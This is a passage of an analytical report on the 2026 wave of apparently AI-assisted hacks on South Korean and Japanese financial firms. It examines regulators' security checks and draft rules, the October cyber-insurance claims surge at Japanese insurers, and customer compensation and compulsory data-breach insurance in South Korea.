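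The leak at Daishin was public by October 28, at most 11 days after the company detected the access. Daiwa Securities in Japan had disclosed the break-in at its supplier three days after it happened. The comparison is a little unfair to Daishin, since a company can notice odd access to a server before it knows that data was taken. The date of the intrusion is not public, so the attacker may have been inside for an hour or for weeks. Lee Chan-jin said on October 28 that major investment firms had suffered widespread hacking the day before. That does not match Daishin's detection date, so he may have meant other incidents or the day the breaches became known.

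The checklist can be blamed only if it applied to these two firms. *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026) describes the 555 as all financial firms, which would include both. That description is probably loose, because South Korea has several hundred asset managers alone, but it would be odd to leave out a well-known brokerage or one of the country's largest asset managers. There is less doubt about the type of server. If outsiders could reach the account-opening server, the items on exposure and access covered it.

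The self-assessment therefore probably covered Daishin, but the commission published only totals, not each firm's answers, so it is unclear whether the assessment failed there. Daishin may have reported a gap in this server but repaired it too late, or it may have rated itself adequate, in which case the checklist missed the problem. The attacker may also have got in before October 8, in which case the relevant failure was in searching for existing intruders. Less is known about Mirae Asset, so its case supports even weaker conclusions.

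Across the financial sector, the commission had confirmed breaches at 16 firms by October 14. The number had reached 20 by October 29, according to 김's *금융사 4곳 중 1곳 보안 '미흡'…연쇄 해킹에 취약점 '줄줄이'* (2026). By November 3, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents, and the number of leaked records had grown from about 100,000 to 473,000, according to *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026). These counts are based on when firms reported incidents, so some of the increase comes from older break-ins found late.

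In mid-October the commission had seen no leak of account numbers. By early November the stolen data included account numbers, but not account passwords. Attackers had also taken about ₩1 billion from accounts in which small crypto exchanges, payment companies and online lending platforms pool customers' funds. No individual customer was known to have lost money.

Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan had all disclosed leaks by October 2, and a month later the commission still counted only four banks among the 37 firms. Reuters' earlier figure of nine was for banks looking into possible attacks. Ten of the 37 were payment companies and similar businesses, five were investment firms and five were savings banks. The large banks' quick closures and checks may have worked, or the attackers may have moved on to easier targets. The later victims were mostly firms with less money and fewer security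 staff.

Lee Eog-weon was blunter on November 5, saying that many attacks since his October 4 order had still come through neglected peripheral systems and that some firms had been unprepared even after a breach elsewhere in their own group, according to 도's *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준* (2026). If he is right, the order was sound but many firms did not fully carry it out.

### From requests to rules

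In early October, regulators could do little more than make requests. 최홍, in *'자율시정·점검'만 강조한 금융당국* (2026), criticized them for relying on spoken warnings and voluntary correction without an adequate legal basis. Firms already had to have an outside body test their systems for weaknesses at least once a year, but the rules did not clearly specify which systems, so tests concentrated on core ones. 김양섭 reported in *금융당국, 해킹 우려 확대에 보안 강화책 '조속 발표'* (2026) that the regular checks had not covered the loan-broker and staff systems that attackers entered.

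The second wave added urgency. Lee and Lim reported on October 28 that the presidential office was to hold an emergency meeting, though it is unclear how much the meeting influenced what followed. On November 3, the National Intelligence Service asked 2,100 public institutions to run emergency checks, according to The Korea Times' *NIS asks 2,100 public institutions to conduct emergency cybersecurity checks* (2026).

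Two days later the Financial Services Commission announced a new inspection of about 580 financial firms. It is much broader than the October checklist and covers everything reachable from outside, including test and temporary systems and connections to business partners. A firm that finds a serious weakness must immediately shut down the affected service and block outside access. It can reopen an important service before the repair only if it has substitute controls and its chief executive approves.

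Firms again inspect themselves first, but this time they must record what they checked and why they reached their conclusions. The FSS and the Financial Security Institute will visit firms whose answers look careless or reveal serious weaknesses. Lee Eog-weon also promised to take into account firms' voluntary efforts to find and fix flaws, which should make it less risky for them to be candid than it was in October.

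The order of the deadlines is questionable. Firms had until November 30 to check the outside connections of systems in their registers, but have until December 31 to check internal controls and unregistered systems, which they are most likely to have forgotten. Unregistered systems probably get the extra month because firms have to find them before they can check them.

On November 18 the commission published draft rules to make some of this permanent, according to *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행* (도, 2026). They would do four things:

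- Firms with at least ₩2 trillion in assets and 300 employees would have to test for weaknesses twice a year.
- The tests would have to include every system connected, directly or indirectly, to the firm's electronic finance systems.
- All firms under the electronic finance law, large or small, would have to list their IT equipment and systems, rank them by importance and name a person responsible for each.
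- The commission could order an extra test when similar breaches hit several firms or when someone finds a serious flaw in widely used software.

The asset list may prove the most valuable requirement, because it deals directly with forgotten systems and applies to small firms too. Twice-yearly testing is a smaller gain, because a server that goes online the day after a test could go untested for nearly six months, while attackers with AI agents can scan for it every day. The power to order extra tests helps with sudden problems such as PHP2Shell, but only after somebody has found the flaw.

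The more frequent tests would also not cover many of the firms attacked later in the autumn, because small firms fall below the thresholds. The commission wants to start with firms that can afford the tests and extend the requirement later. In the meantime, it plans to offer smaller firms an AI service that looks for weaknesses and suggests fixes.

None of this was binding by early December. The commission was aiming for the first quarter of 2027, as 이 reported in *대형 금융사 보안 취약점 점검 연 2회로…IT자산 관리 의무화* (2026). The more frequent and broader tests for large firms were due to start on November 30 as administrative guidance, which has no legal force. The commission also wanted the power to order firms to fix weaknesses they have long left open, and to fine firms that do not comply.

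South Korean financial firms have to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, and the commission plans to lift that requirement and has set up a task force to work on it. The commission argues that firms need AI to defend themselves against AI, and that the separation rules make AI tools hard to use. But lifting the rules could create new routes into internal systems just as regulators are telling firms to close old ones. The effect will depend largely on what replaces the rules. One option is zero trust, in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network.

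### Company spending and mandatory standards

Lee Eog-weon told chief executives that security was an essential investment and their own responsibility, not a technical matter for the IT department. There is a good case for this, because only the firm can shut down its own forgotten servers, and it must pay staff to monitor alerts at night. Executives also decide whether a tool's convenience for brokers is worth the risk of exposing it to the internet.

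Jung Kwang-min, a professor at POSTECH, a science and technology university in Pohang, thinks this is not enough. He argues that automated attacks now unfold in seconds, so no company can stop all of them by spending more on its own. He wants companies to keep investing and the government to mandate a level of security suited to automated attacks, according to 홍's *해킹 터지면 '반짝' 관심⋯사이버 보험 실제 수요는 제자리걸음* (2026).

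The impossibility of perfect defense does not favor mandatory standards over spending, because no standard can stop every attack either. A better argument for standards is that a company suffers only part of the harm from its own weak security. Customers whose data leaks face scams afterward, and attackers can use what they learn at one firm against the next. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security, which a common minimum can partly correct.

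The commission also plans a common monitoring system through which large firms would share the attack methods, addresses and malicious programs they detect. A trial was planned for December, with use across the sector in the first quarter of 2027. A small payment company could then block an attack that a bank had seen an hour earlier, which it could hardly do on its own budget.

The record of mandatory standards in South Korea is mixed, though. The annual test was already compulsory, but it missed the systems that mattered because its scope was vague. A detailed rule can also fail, by encouraging firms to complete a checklist instead of looking for their weaknesses. Newspim's *'체크리스트'로는 못 막는 AI 해킹…"실시간 탐지 의무화해야"* (2026) argues that checklists cannot stop AI hacking and that real-time detection should be compulsory. But real-time monitoring was already on the October checklist, and some firms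 reported that they did not have it. A legal duty would give them a stronger reason to set it up, but small firms would still need the money or a shared service.

Jung and Lee Eog-weon disagree less than they seem to, since Jung wants companies to keep spending and Lee's commission is writing rules. Deciding what the rules should require is harder. The experience of Woori and NongHyup supports a few specific duties, such as using multi-factor authentication on every system that outsiders can reach and taking systems offline if they do not need to be online. An inspector can check both fairly easily, and neither depends on predicting which AI tool an attacker will use next.

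## The October claims surge at Japan's insurers

Insurers bear some of the cost of a breach, and the first public figures on this came from Japan. On November 19, Tokio Marine and Sompo, two of the country's three biggest property insurance groups, said at earnings briefings that cyber claims had jumped in October. Tokio Marine had received three times as many claim notifications as usual, and Sompo's claims were 2.5 times their average for the year to September 30, according to Claims Journal's *AI-fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (2026). The surge had not yet reduced earnings much.

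Those two multiples are nearly all that is public about the claims. Neither comes with a claim count or an amount of money, and Claims Journal gives no claims figure for MS&AD, the third big group. If MS&AD had an ordinary October, the rise across the market was well short of triple.

### Notifications, attacks and costs

The size of an increase can't be judged from a multiple alone. Tokio Marine's notifications could have risen from 10 a month to 30, or from 200 to 600. The two companies may also have counted different things, since Tokio Marine's figure is for notifications and Sompo's is for "claims", which could be a narrower category. Sompo's average includes September, when incidents in Japan were already rising, so a comparison with early 2026 might give a higher multiple.

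Growth in the number of policies, by contrast, would make the October rise in claims look larger than it was per policy. Japanese insurers had about 26,000 cyber contracts in the 2016 financial year and about 345,000 in 2025, according to IT之家's *网络攻击、数据泄露频发，日本企业投保网络安全保险需求激增* (2026), which relays a report by ITmedia. That is average growth of about 33% a year. If Sompo's business has kept growing at that pace, it had noticeably more policies in October than on average over the previous year, and claims per policy rose to about 2.1 times the average rather than 2.5 times. This estimate is rough because growth may have slowed and Sompo may not match the market.

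Notifications could also triple without attacks tripling. The break-in at Scala, the supplier that exposed Daiwa's customer data, affected up to five client companies. If Scala and all five clients had cyber insurance, that one break-in could have led to six notifications. Sompo's main insurance company was among the five, and about 60,000 of its customer records may have leaked, according to 三村's *損保ジャパン、約6万件の顧客情報漏えいの可能性 大和証券・シチズン時計と同じ委託先に不正アクセス* (2026). The ransomware attack on IDC Frontier interrupted services for hundreds of clients, and any of them with cover for lost income had a reason to notify an insurer. A few incidents like these could account for much of the October increase.

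Some of the notifications will cost insurers little or nothing. A company in the position of JR East or JR Kyushu, whose warnings of a leak were probably false alarms, would be sensible to notify its insurer at once, but it may have little to claim beyond the cost of investigating and writing to customers. Other notifications will lead to larger claims as companies discover more damage. For example, a company that reported a suspicious login in October may learn in January that it lost a million records.

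The share of claims that came from AI-linked attacks is also unknown. Claims Journal uses "AI-fueled" in its headline and describes attackers' methods as increasingly sophisticated, but the insurers' multiples cover all cyber claims. Insurers may never be able to separate AI-linked claims from the rest, because most policies cover both. Claims handlers therefore don't need to establish whether AI was used, and few victims could tell them.

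It is also unclear how many notifications came from the PHP2Shell flaws, which became public on the night of October 21. Neither insurer is known to have excluded these notifications, so the October figures presumably include any that arrived by the end of the month. But they can hardly explain the whole increase. If notifications had been normal for the first 21 days, the last ten days would have needed a little over seven times the usual rate to triple the monthly total. The breaches at Daiwa's supplier, IDC Frontier and others in early October also make a normal first three weeks implausible. Many companies took their websites down on October 22 as a precaution, and whether a policy covers the lost income depends on its wording. Intrusions that companies discovered later would appear in the November or December figures.

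### Why profits have held so far

Timing partly explains why Japanese insurers reported no large loss in November. Their financial year runs from April to March, so the half-year results behind the November briefings covered the period to September 30, before any of the October notifications arrived. The results for the quarter to December will be the first to include them. The November results are therefore weak evidence that the claims are cheap.

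The other part is that a single bad month changes a year's total less than one might expect. If claims run at *r* times the usual rate for *m* months and are normal for the rest of the year, the year's count compared with a usual year is:

1 + *m* × (*r* − 1) ÷ 12

One month at triple the usual rate would raise the year's claims by about 17% (2/12), and one month at Sompo's 2.5 times would raise them by 12.5%. US insurers reported more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to Claims Journal. If Japan's surge had ended on October 31, its full-year increase would therefore have been about the size of the US increase in 2025. If claims stayed at triple the usual rate for the six months from October to the end of the Japanese financial year, the year's count would double.

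Extra claims reduce profit by a larger percentage than they raise the number of claims. A hypothetical insurer collects ¥10 billion a year in cyber premiums. In a usual year it pays ¥4.5 billion in claims and spends ¥3.5 billion on commissions, staff and other expenses, leaving a profit of ¥2 billion. The table assumes that the extra claims cost as much on average as ordinary ones, that premiums don't change, and that there is no reinsurance.

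| Months at triple the usual rate | Claims in the year, compared with usual | Cost of claims | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | ¥4.5 billion | ¥2 billion profit |
| 1 | 117% | ¥5.25 billion | ¥1.25 billion profit |
| 2 | 133% | ¥6 billion | ¥0.5 billion profit |
| 3 | 150% | ¥6.75 billion | ¥0.25 billion loss |
| 6 | 200% | ¥9 billion | ¥2.5 billion loss |

One month of claims at triple the usual rate costs this insurer more than a third of its yearly profit on cyber policies, and three such months cause a loss. The result also depends heavily on the cost of each claim. If the extra claims cost half as much as usual ones, the insurer could take five such months and still make a small profit, but if they cost twice as much, two months would cause a loss. These figures do not describe Tokio Marine or Sompo, which did not give their cyber insurance margins in their public statements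 about October.

Even a bad year in cyber insurance may barely affect a large group's profit. Tokio Marine's net income was ¥899.3 billion for the nine months to December 2025, according to Recamara's *Tokio Marine leans on overseas growth as domestic non-life profit weakens*. A hundred cyber payouts of ¥300 million each would total ¥30 billion, or about 3% of that income, before tax and any reinsurance recoveries. Weather probably still affects profit more. The three groups' combined profit rose in the year to March 2026, and the Financial Services Agency's *Overview of Financial Results of Major Non-Life Insurance Groups* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to fewer natural disasters.

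Yoshinari Endo, a managing executive officer at Tokio Marine, gave the most detailed forecast on November 19. He expects the claims to have some effect on full-year results but thinks losses will stay within the assumptions of the company's original plan. Tokio Marine also expects its cyber business to remain profitable in the year to March 2027. The claims can affect results without breaching the plan or eliminating the profit because an insurer's plan normally allows for some bad months, and October may have used up part of that allowance.

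The forecast deserves some weight because Endo has seen the claims files, which outsiders have not, and a listed company has good reason not to mislead investors about its profits. But it came only seven weeks after the start of October. At that point many investigations were probably unfinished, and most lawsuits over the leaks, if there are any, had not begun. The forecast also depends on how many more months bring claims like October's. By early December neither company seems to have published a figure for November, which would be the most useful number for judging the forecast.

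The insurers have also had to pay for breaches of their own. On November 5 Tokio Marine Direct, a Tokio Marine group company that sells car insurance, announced an intrusion into its website for policyholders. It suspended online procedures, and data on 74 contracts may have leaked, according to すまほん!!'s *「ドコモの自動車保険」の引受会社にも不正アクセス、契約者情報が漏えい。Web手続きを全面停止* (2026). The cost is presumably tiny compared with the group's profit.

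### How much of a loss the usual limits cover

Payout limits also protect the insurers by capping the loss on each contract, though insurers can't know how many contracts will have a claim. Claims Journal reports that the standard limit per contract is between ¥100 million (roughly $630,000) and several times that amount. IT之家 gives a higher range, saying that many companies choose limits of ¥500 million to ¥1 billion. The two ranges may describe different customers, since a small manufacturer needs less cover than a brokerage with a million clients.

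Compensating customers can by itself use up a low policy limit. *Japanese companies compensate users as cyberattacks buffet economy* (CNA, 2026) reports that GMO is compensating customers for losses from the attack on its currency trading service. At the ¥5,000 a person that GMO promised, a ¥100 million limit is enough for 20,000 people. A company with 110,000 affected customers, as Daiwa had, would need ¥550 million. Some policies don't cover voluntary payments like this, so the company might have to pay the full amount itself.

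Two sources give quite different figures for the cost of an incident. In a survey by Japan's National Police Agency of organizations hit by ransomware, recovery cost more than ¥10 million in about 60% of cases and more than ¥100 million in several, according to IT之家. This suggests that a limit of ¥100 million would have been enough for recovery in most cases. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, put the median loss from an incident at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 some 15 years earlier. That is about ¥480 million at the exchange rate in Claims Journal. A ¥100 million limit would cover about a fifth of it and a ¥500 million limit all of it, if every cost were insured and there were no deductible.

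The police figures are probably the better guide for a small Japanese company. They come from Japanese victims, and about 60% of the ransomware victims in the first half of 2026 were small or medium-sized firms. But the figures include only recovery costs, not compensation or lost sales. Pain and Romanosky's median covers more kinds of loss, but large losses are more likely to become public, which tends to push such figures up.

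On either reading, the worst cases far exceed the usual limits. Pain and Romanosky found that the most expensive tenth of incidents in 2024 cost more than $28 million on average, or about ¥4.4 billion. A company with a ¥1 billion limit would bear at least ¥3.4 billion of such a loss itself. This helps the insurers' results but hurts the policyholder, and it may be why so many customers have been asking for more cover.

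### Inquiries and sales

Existing customers seem to have wanted more protection. Sompo was getting three times as many questions as normal about higher limits or extra items of cover, according to Junsuke Koike, one of the group's executive vice presidents. IT之家 also reports that inquiries tripled at Sompo's main insurance company, but compared with the month before. Its examples sound more like new customers asking how soon cover could begin and what help they would get after an incident. Both reports may describe the same figure.

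A new customer brings a new premium and another possible claim. When an existing customer raises its limit from ¥100 million to ¥300 million, the insurer's maximum loss on that contract triples, but the number of contracts stays the same. Policy counts will therefore understate any growth in the insurers' exposure after October.

An inquiry also may not lead to a sale, because the customer has to accept the price and the insurer has to agree to provide cover. Tokio Marine may limit payouts or tighten terms for riskier companies, so some companies seeking more cover could get less than they wanted. Insurers also have to consider why a company is asking now, since one that has just noticed unusual activity in its logs has more reason than most to seek cover.

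Inquiries about cyber insurance also rose in South Korea after hackers stole SIM card data from SK Telecom in 2025. An insurance industry source told 홍 that large companies that inquired were relatively likely to buy a policy, but small ones often did not, mainly because of the cost. The source said interest jumps after each big hack and soon fades. Japan's market is more developed, so more of its inquiries may turn into contracts, but nobody has yet published sales figures for October or November that would show whether they did.

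Ziegler (2026) reported on November 4 in *Nach schweren Hackerangriffen steigt bei Unternehmen in Japan die Nachfrage nach speziellen* that more and more Japanese companies were taking out cyber insurance. That is very likely true, but it was also true before the attacks. Contracts have been growing by a third a year on average, so evidence of an October effect would have to show sales rising faster than that.

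Cyber insurance has the most room to grow among small firms. In a 2025 survey by the General Insurance Association of Japan, only 8.8% of small and medium-sized business owners said they had it, up from 4.1% in 2021. That is an increase of only about one percentage point a year. About half of the owners did not know such insurance existed.

Yasuko Fukuda, a senior executive officer at MS&AD, said at the company's briefing that there is "significant room for the market to expand." Insurers have an interest in telling investors this, and low take-up can also mean that customers found the price too high, but the finding on awareness supports Fukuda because owners who have never heard of a product have not rejected it. A month of headlines about hacked companies may have raised awareness more than years of advertising. Sompo's new scanning service could also help, since it offers companies without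 a policy a one-time check of their exposed systems before they decide whether to buy one, according to FinWave Japan's *損保ジャパンなど3社、サイバー保険契約者へASM提供を12月1日から開始* (2026).

For now, most small firms that are attacked pay for everything themselves. The police recorded 123 ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, about 74 of them at small or medium-sized firms. If those firms were insured at the rate in the survey, only six or seven had a policy. The losses of the other 67 or so would not appear in insurers' figures, however large the surge in claims.

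## What South Korean companies may owe and what compulsory insurance pays

South Korean law requires many companies to show that they can compensate people whose personal data they leak, and buying insurance is one way to do so. But the law requires at most ₩1 billion of cover, and insurers have paid out very little under these policies. Most of the cost of the autumn's breaches will probably stay with the companies, or with customers who can't prove that a leak harmed them.

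### Fines and security spending

Fitch expected the bank breaches to lead to penalties, compensation and security spending, and its analyst Karen Wu warned in October that the risk could grow if criminals used the stolen data in phishing or scam text messages, Claims Journal reported. Fitch had seen no material losses by then, but it mainly judges whether borrowers can repay their debts, and a fraud that takes one customer's savings can be immaterial to that judgment. Fitch also made its assessment before the second wave of attacks and the news that thieves had taken about ₩1 billion from small financial firms' pooled accounts.

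Another rating agency, Korea Ratings, lists more kinds of cost: recovery, interrupted business, fines, damages and lost customers. According to 이도훈's report on the agency's study, a bank that loses investors' trust may also have to pay more interest on its bonds, which would cut its margin on loans. In March 2026, Korea Ratings lowered Lotte Card's risk management score after a leak that affected about 2.97 million customers, according to Park's *Cyber risk gains ground in Korean financial firms' credit ratings* (2026).

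Fines could become the largest cost for some companies. Since September 11, 2026, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its total revenue for serious and repeated leaks, according to 최's *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"* (2026). A bank with one small leak is unlikely to face the maximum. But the commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, told lawmakers on October 13 that the regulator would concentrate on leaks at financial firms and major public bodies, as 안세준 and 최효경 reported in *개보위원장 "개인신용정보 유출에 무거운 책임감"* (2026).

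The regulator also plans to reduce fines for companies that can prove they invested in protecting personal data. The reduction could reach 40% of the base amount, which the regulator then adjusts for other factors such as the severity of the violation. Only investment in the three business years before the violation would count, so the budgets that banks have announced since October can't reduce a fine for October's leaks. An official warned that security spending with no direct link to personal data would rarely qualify, 최 reported.

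Those budgets are large. In the table, the 2025 spending comes from 김's *보안에 1200억 쏟은 KB·신한·하나···고객정보는 뚫렸다* (2026), and the 2027 plans and counts of affected customers come from Lee's *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026).

| Bank | Customers affected | Security spending in 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | about 25,000 | ₩31.7 billion | ₩115 billion |
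| KB Kookmin | 2,210 | ₩39.3 billion | more than ₩100 billion (under consideration) |
| Hana | 89 | ₩53.0 billion | ₩100.1 billion |

KB Kookmin's own count was 119 customers in early October and grew almost nineteenfold in about a month. An early estimate of a breach's cost can be wrong by as much.

Hana spent the most in 2025 and had the smallest leak, while Shinhan spent the least and had the largest. Three banks are too few to show that spending made the difference. 김 notes that attackers got into all three despite their security certificates, specialist teams and constant monitoring.

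Banks also don't spend everything they budget. According to Lee, four major banks (the three in the table and Woori) will use between 60% and 87% of this year's security budgets, and KB Kookmin expects to spend only ₩52 billion of its ₩86.1 billion. But Shinhan's planned budget is about 2.8 times its 2026 allocation of ₩40.6 billion, so even 60% of it would be ₩69 billion, more than this year's entire allocation.

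### The promise of full compensation

Shinhan's president, Jung Sang-hyuk, promised in a public apology to compensate customers in full for any losses, according to 뉴스토마토's *금융사 해킹 16곳…'전액 보상' 어디까지* (2026). At the parliamentary audit on October 19, the presidents of KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana promised full compensation for "secondary harm", according to 이데일리's *KB국민·신한·하나은행장 "정보유출 고객 2차 피해 시 전액 보상"* (2026). Secondary harm is a later loss, such as one from a scam that uses the leaked data. The promise doesn't cover the leak itself, although lawmakers asked the banks to consider compensating customers for that too.

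The banks promised full compensation before deciding how it would work. On October 6 they still had to settle with regulators which losses would qualify and how customers would claim, according to 박가연's *'정보만 유출돼도 보상?'…AI 해킹에 뚫린 은행권, '전액 보상' 기준은 아직* (2026). Eight days later, 뉴스토마토 reported that the criteria were still unclear.

The customer's main difficulty is proving that the leak caused the loss. Suppose a Shinhan customer gets a call offering a cheaper loan and sends the caller a ₩5 million "fee". A bank statement proves the payment, and Shinhan's notice proves that the customer's data leaked, but neither proves that the caller used data from Shinhan. The caller may have dialed at random or bought the customer's name and number from one of many other leaks. SK Telecom's 2025 breach alone affected some 23 million people, more than two-fifths of the country's population. To settle the question,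 the police would probably have to catch the caller and find out where the number came from.

Some leaked data is distinctive enough to help identify its source. The Shinhan data included annual incomes and loan limits that the bank had collected from loan applications, according to 조현아's *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임…1인당 배상액 얼마나* (2026). A caller who quotes the exact loan limit from an application very likely got it from this leak or from somebody who handled the application, whereas a name and phone number could have come from almost anywhere. A bank could make its promise much more useful by accepting such a match as sufficient proof that the data came from its leak, unless it had evidence of another source.

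If a bank compensates a customer who could not have won in court, its insurer may treat the payment as voluntary and refuse to cover it. If the bank instead demands the proof a court would require, its promise of compensation adds little to customers' existing rights.

### What customers can win in court

Under South Korean law, a person whose data leaked can claim statutory damages of up to ₩3 million without proving the size of any loss. The company must pay unless it proves it was not at fault, and the court decides the amount. 조현아 reports that a Seoul law firm has been recruiting Shinhan customers for such a suit. The firm charges ₩10,000 to join and 10% of any award, and is considering claims of ₩100,000 to ₩300,000 per person.

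Courts have often awarded ₩100,000 a person, for example after leaks at three card companies in 2014 and at the online retailer Interpark in 2016. After the law firm's charges, a Shinhan customer would keep ₩80,000 of that. Many customers will probably decide that suing isn't worth the trouble, so the bank's costs depend as much on how many people sue as on the size of the award.

| Award per customer | If 5% of the 25,000 customers win | If all of them win |
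|---|---|---|
| ₩100,000 (a common award) | ₩125 million | ₩2.5 billion |
| ₩300,000 (the top of the planned claims) | ₩375 million | ₩7.5 billion |
| ₩3 million (the legal maximum) | ₩3.75 billion | ₩75 billion |

Shinhan plans to raise its security budget by ₩74.4 billion in 2027, about 30 times what it would cost to pay every affected customer ₩100,000. Part of that increase might have happened anyway, but the breach will probably still cost Shinhan more in security improvements, which insurance doesn't cover, than in damages.

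Customers can also lose in court. In December 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim for ₩300,000 against the operator of the website Happy Campus. The court held that statutory damages are not meant for cases with clearly no harm. It said judges should consider what kind of data leaked, whether outsiders could have seen it, and how likely further harm is.

By these tests, the Shinhan customers seem to have a fairly strong case. Incomes and loan limits are sensitive, and the leak also included 66 resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use as national identification. The attacker searched for Telegram groups that trade in Korean data, which doesn't prove a sale but makes it harder to argue that nobody else was likely to see the data.

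### Who must have cover, and how much

Companies must prepare for such claims if they have annual revenue of at least ₩1 billion and hold data on a daily average of at least 10,000 people, according to 정's *해킹 공포에 손보사 '사이버패키지' 보험료 43% 급증* (2026). They can buy insurance, join a mutual-aid scheme or set aside reserves. The requirement is meant to ensure that they have money to compensate people whose data they leak.

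The minimum amount depends on the company's size, as 김 and 홍 explain in *사이버보험 법정기준 10억… 그 이상 가입하는 기업 20%뿐* (2026). The rules divide companies into three bands by the number of people whose data they hold, and each of those into three by revenue:

- **People:** 10,000 to just under 100,000, 100,000 to just under 1 million, or 1 million and more.
- **Revenue:** ₩1 billion to ₩5 billion, above ₩5 billion and up to ₩80 billion, or above ₩80 billion.

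This makes nine tiers, with minimums from ₩50 million for the smallest companies to ₩1 billion for the largest. The top tier is so broad that a telecom company with 23 million customers has the same minimum as a retailer with 1 million customers and revenue just above ₩80 billion.

김 and 홍 report from insurance industry data that about 80% of the companies that had bought this insurance in the first half of 2026 held only the minimum coverage. This is a sign of widespread underinsurance but overstates it somewhat, because a company with minimum coverage may also have a voluntary package policy. The figure also excludes companies that set aside reserves and those that ignore the duty.

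South Korea's privacy regulator can fine a company up to ₩30 million for disobeying an order to get insurance, but it has never done so. One reason it gives is that it struggles to identify which companies the rule covers. This is plausible, since a company's accounts normally state its revenue but not how many people's data it holds. A company that knows the regulator has this difficulty has little reason to fear a fine for going without insurance.

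Financial firms, payment companies and similar businesses must separately insure their liability for electronic financial transactions. Roughly, personal-data insurance covers the leak of a customer's loan details, while electronic-finance insurance covers money that a hacker moves out of the customer's account. The hypothetical customer who sent ₩5 million to a scammer may get nothing from either policy, because the customer ordered the transfer and its connection with the leak is hard to prove.

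Reports on compulsory cyber insurance don't always separate its two kinds. 정 reports ₩8 billion in direct premiums for both kinds combined at five large insurers in the first half of 2026, down 5.7% from a year earlier. 박진혁 reports ₩4.53 billion for personal-data cover alone, down 2.7%. The ₩50 million to ₩1 billion minimums apply only to personal-data cover.

### Dividing the limit among the victims

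The minimums look very small next to the number of people a large leak affects. The table shows the payout limit divided equally among everyone affected.

| Payout limit | People affected | Amount for each |
|---|---|---|
| ₩50 million (the lowest minimum) | 10,000 | ₩5,000 |
| ₩50 million | just under 100,000 | about ₩500 |
| ₩1 billion (the highest minimum) | 1 million | ₩1,000 |
| ₩1 billion | 23 million | about ₩43 |
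| ₩100 billion (SK Telecom's later limit) | 23 million | about ₩4,350 |

These amounts are all far below the ₩100,000 that courts have often awarded each victim, but most victims never sue, so the actual shortfall is smaller. A ₩1 billion limit would cover awards of ₩100,000 to 10,000 people, or 1% of a million victims. If 2% sued and won, the company would have to pay half of the total itself.

The largest case so far is SK Telecom's. A mediation committee under the privacy regulator recommended that the company pay ₩300,000 a person, and SK Telecom rejected this in November 2025. It could do so because mediation binds a company only if it accepts the result. Applied to everyone affected, the award would have cost:

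23 million × ₩300,000 = ₩6.9 trillion

SK Telecom has since raised its insurance limit to ₩100 billion, about 1.4% of that sum. The new limit would cover ₩300,000 each for about 333,000 people, or one victim in 69.

SK Telecom isn't a very good example of low insurance limits encouraging companies to avoid paying compensation, though 김 and 홍 use it to support that criticism. Had the company already held its ₩100 billion policy in 2025, it would still have had to find about ₩6.8 trillion itself, so it would almost certainly have refused to pay anyway. The retailer Coupang rejected a recommended ₩100,000 a person over its 2025 leak, which also suggests that companies refuse mainly because of the total cost. The criticism fits a small company better, since a few hundred million won of extra insurance might make a settlement affordable.

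### Why insurers have paid so little

Insurers paid nothing from 2022 to July 2026 under the five largest banks' personal-data policies, which had a basic limit of ₩70 billion, according to 서울신문's *700억 보장에도 지급 '0원'… 5대 은행 개인정보 배상보험 '빈틈'* (2026). The ₩70 billion appears to be the banks' combined total, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the average limit is ₩14 billion a bank, which is 14 times the highest legal minimum and enough to pay ₩300,000 to each of Shinhan's 25,000 affected customers with ₩6.5 billion left over.

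The lack of payouts to the banks is weak evidence that the policies don't work. The period ended before the autumn attacks, and the biggest recent leaks were at other kinds of companies, such as SK Telecom, Coupang and Lotte Card. Five banks with no large leak would have had little to claim.

Across all sectors, insurers made only 25 payments in the same period, fewer than one every two months. The payments totaled ₩1.298 billion and averaged about ₩52 million. In the first half of 2026 alone, five insurers collected ₩4.53 billion in premiums for this cover, more than three times the total paid out. If premiums had been at that level throughout the period, insurers would have paid out about 3% of them.

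서울신문 blames the very small number of payments, 25 in a country with so many leaks, on the difficulty of proving that a company is liable and how much a customer lost. The court cases support this. Victims who can prove a large loss still have to connect it to a particular leak, and victims who rely on statutory damages stand to gain about ₩100,000, which gives them little reason to go to court. Low limits can't be the main explanation, because they reduce the size of payments and not how many are made.

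Delay is probably another factor, since the rejected mediation awards have postponed any settlement. Payments for the large leaks of 2025 may arrive in 2027 or later. Some claims were presumably too small to exceed the deductible, and some companies that should have had insurance did not. There are no public figures for how much each factor contributed, but the problem of proof is the best-supported explanation.

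Kim Su-bin, a researcher at the Korea Insurance Research Institute, gave 정 the insurers' contrasting view that the compulsory limits are much too small for such an unpredictable risk. Kim may well be right about rare, enormous leaks, but the payment record gives little sign that companies have been running out of cover for ordinary ones.

### Higher minimums or fewer companies

Insurers have discussed a new tier for companies that hold data on at least 10 million people. In that tier, the minimum cover for a company with revenue above ₩10 trillion could rise to ₩100 billion, a hundred times the highest minimum now required. An industry source told 김 and 홍 that ten times as much cover costs less than ten times as much. This is true of most insurance, because few losses are large enough to reach the upper part of a high limit.

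The proposal would help victims less than its size suggests. Companies with revenue above ₩10 trillion can usually pay a ₩100 billion claim without insurance, and SK Telecom has already bought that much coverage voluntarily. The new tier would mainly move part of the cost of a large leak from shareholders to insurers. It could help indirectly if insurers demanded better security before selling such large policies.

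The privacy regulator, by contrast, proposed in March 2025 to limit the duty to companies with revenue of at least ₩150 billion and data on at least 1 million people, saying it can't identify all the smaller ones. The proposal had evidently not taken effect by October 2026, when 정 still gave the thresholds as ₩1 billion and 10,000 people.

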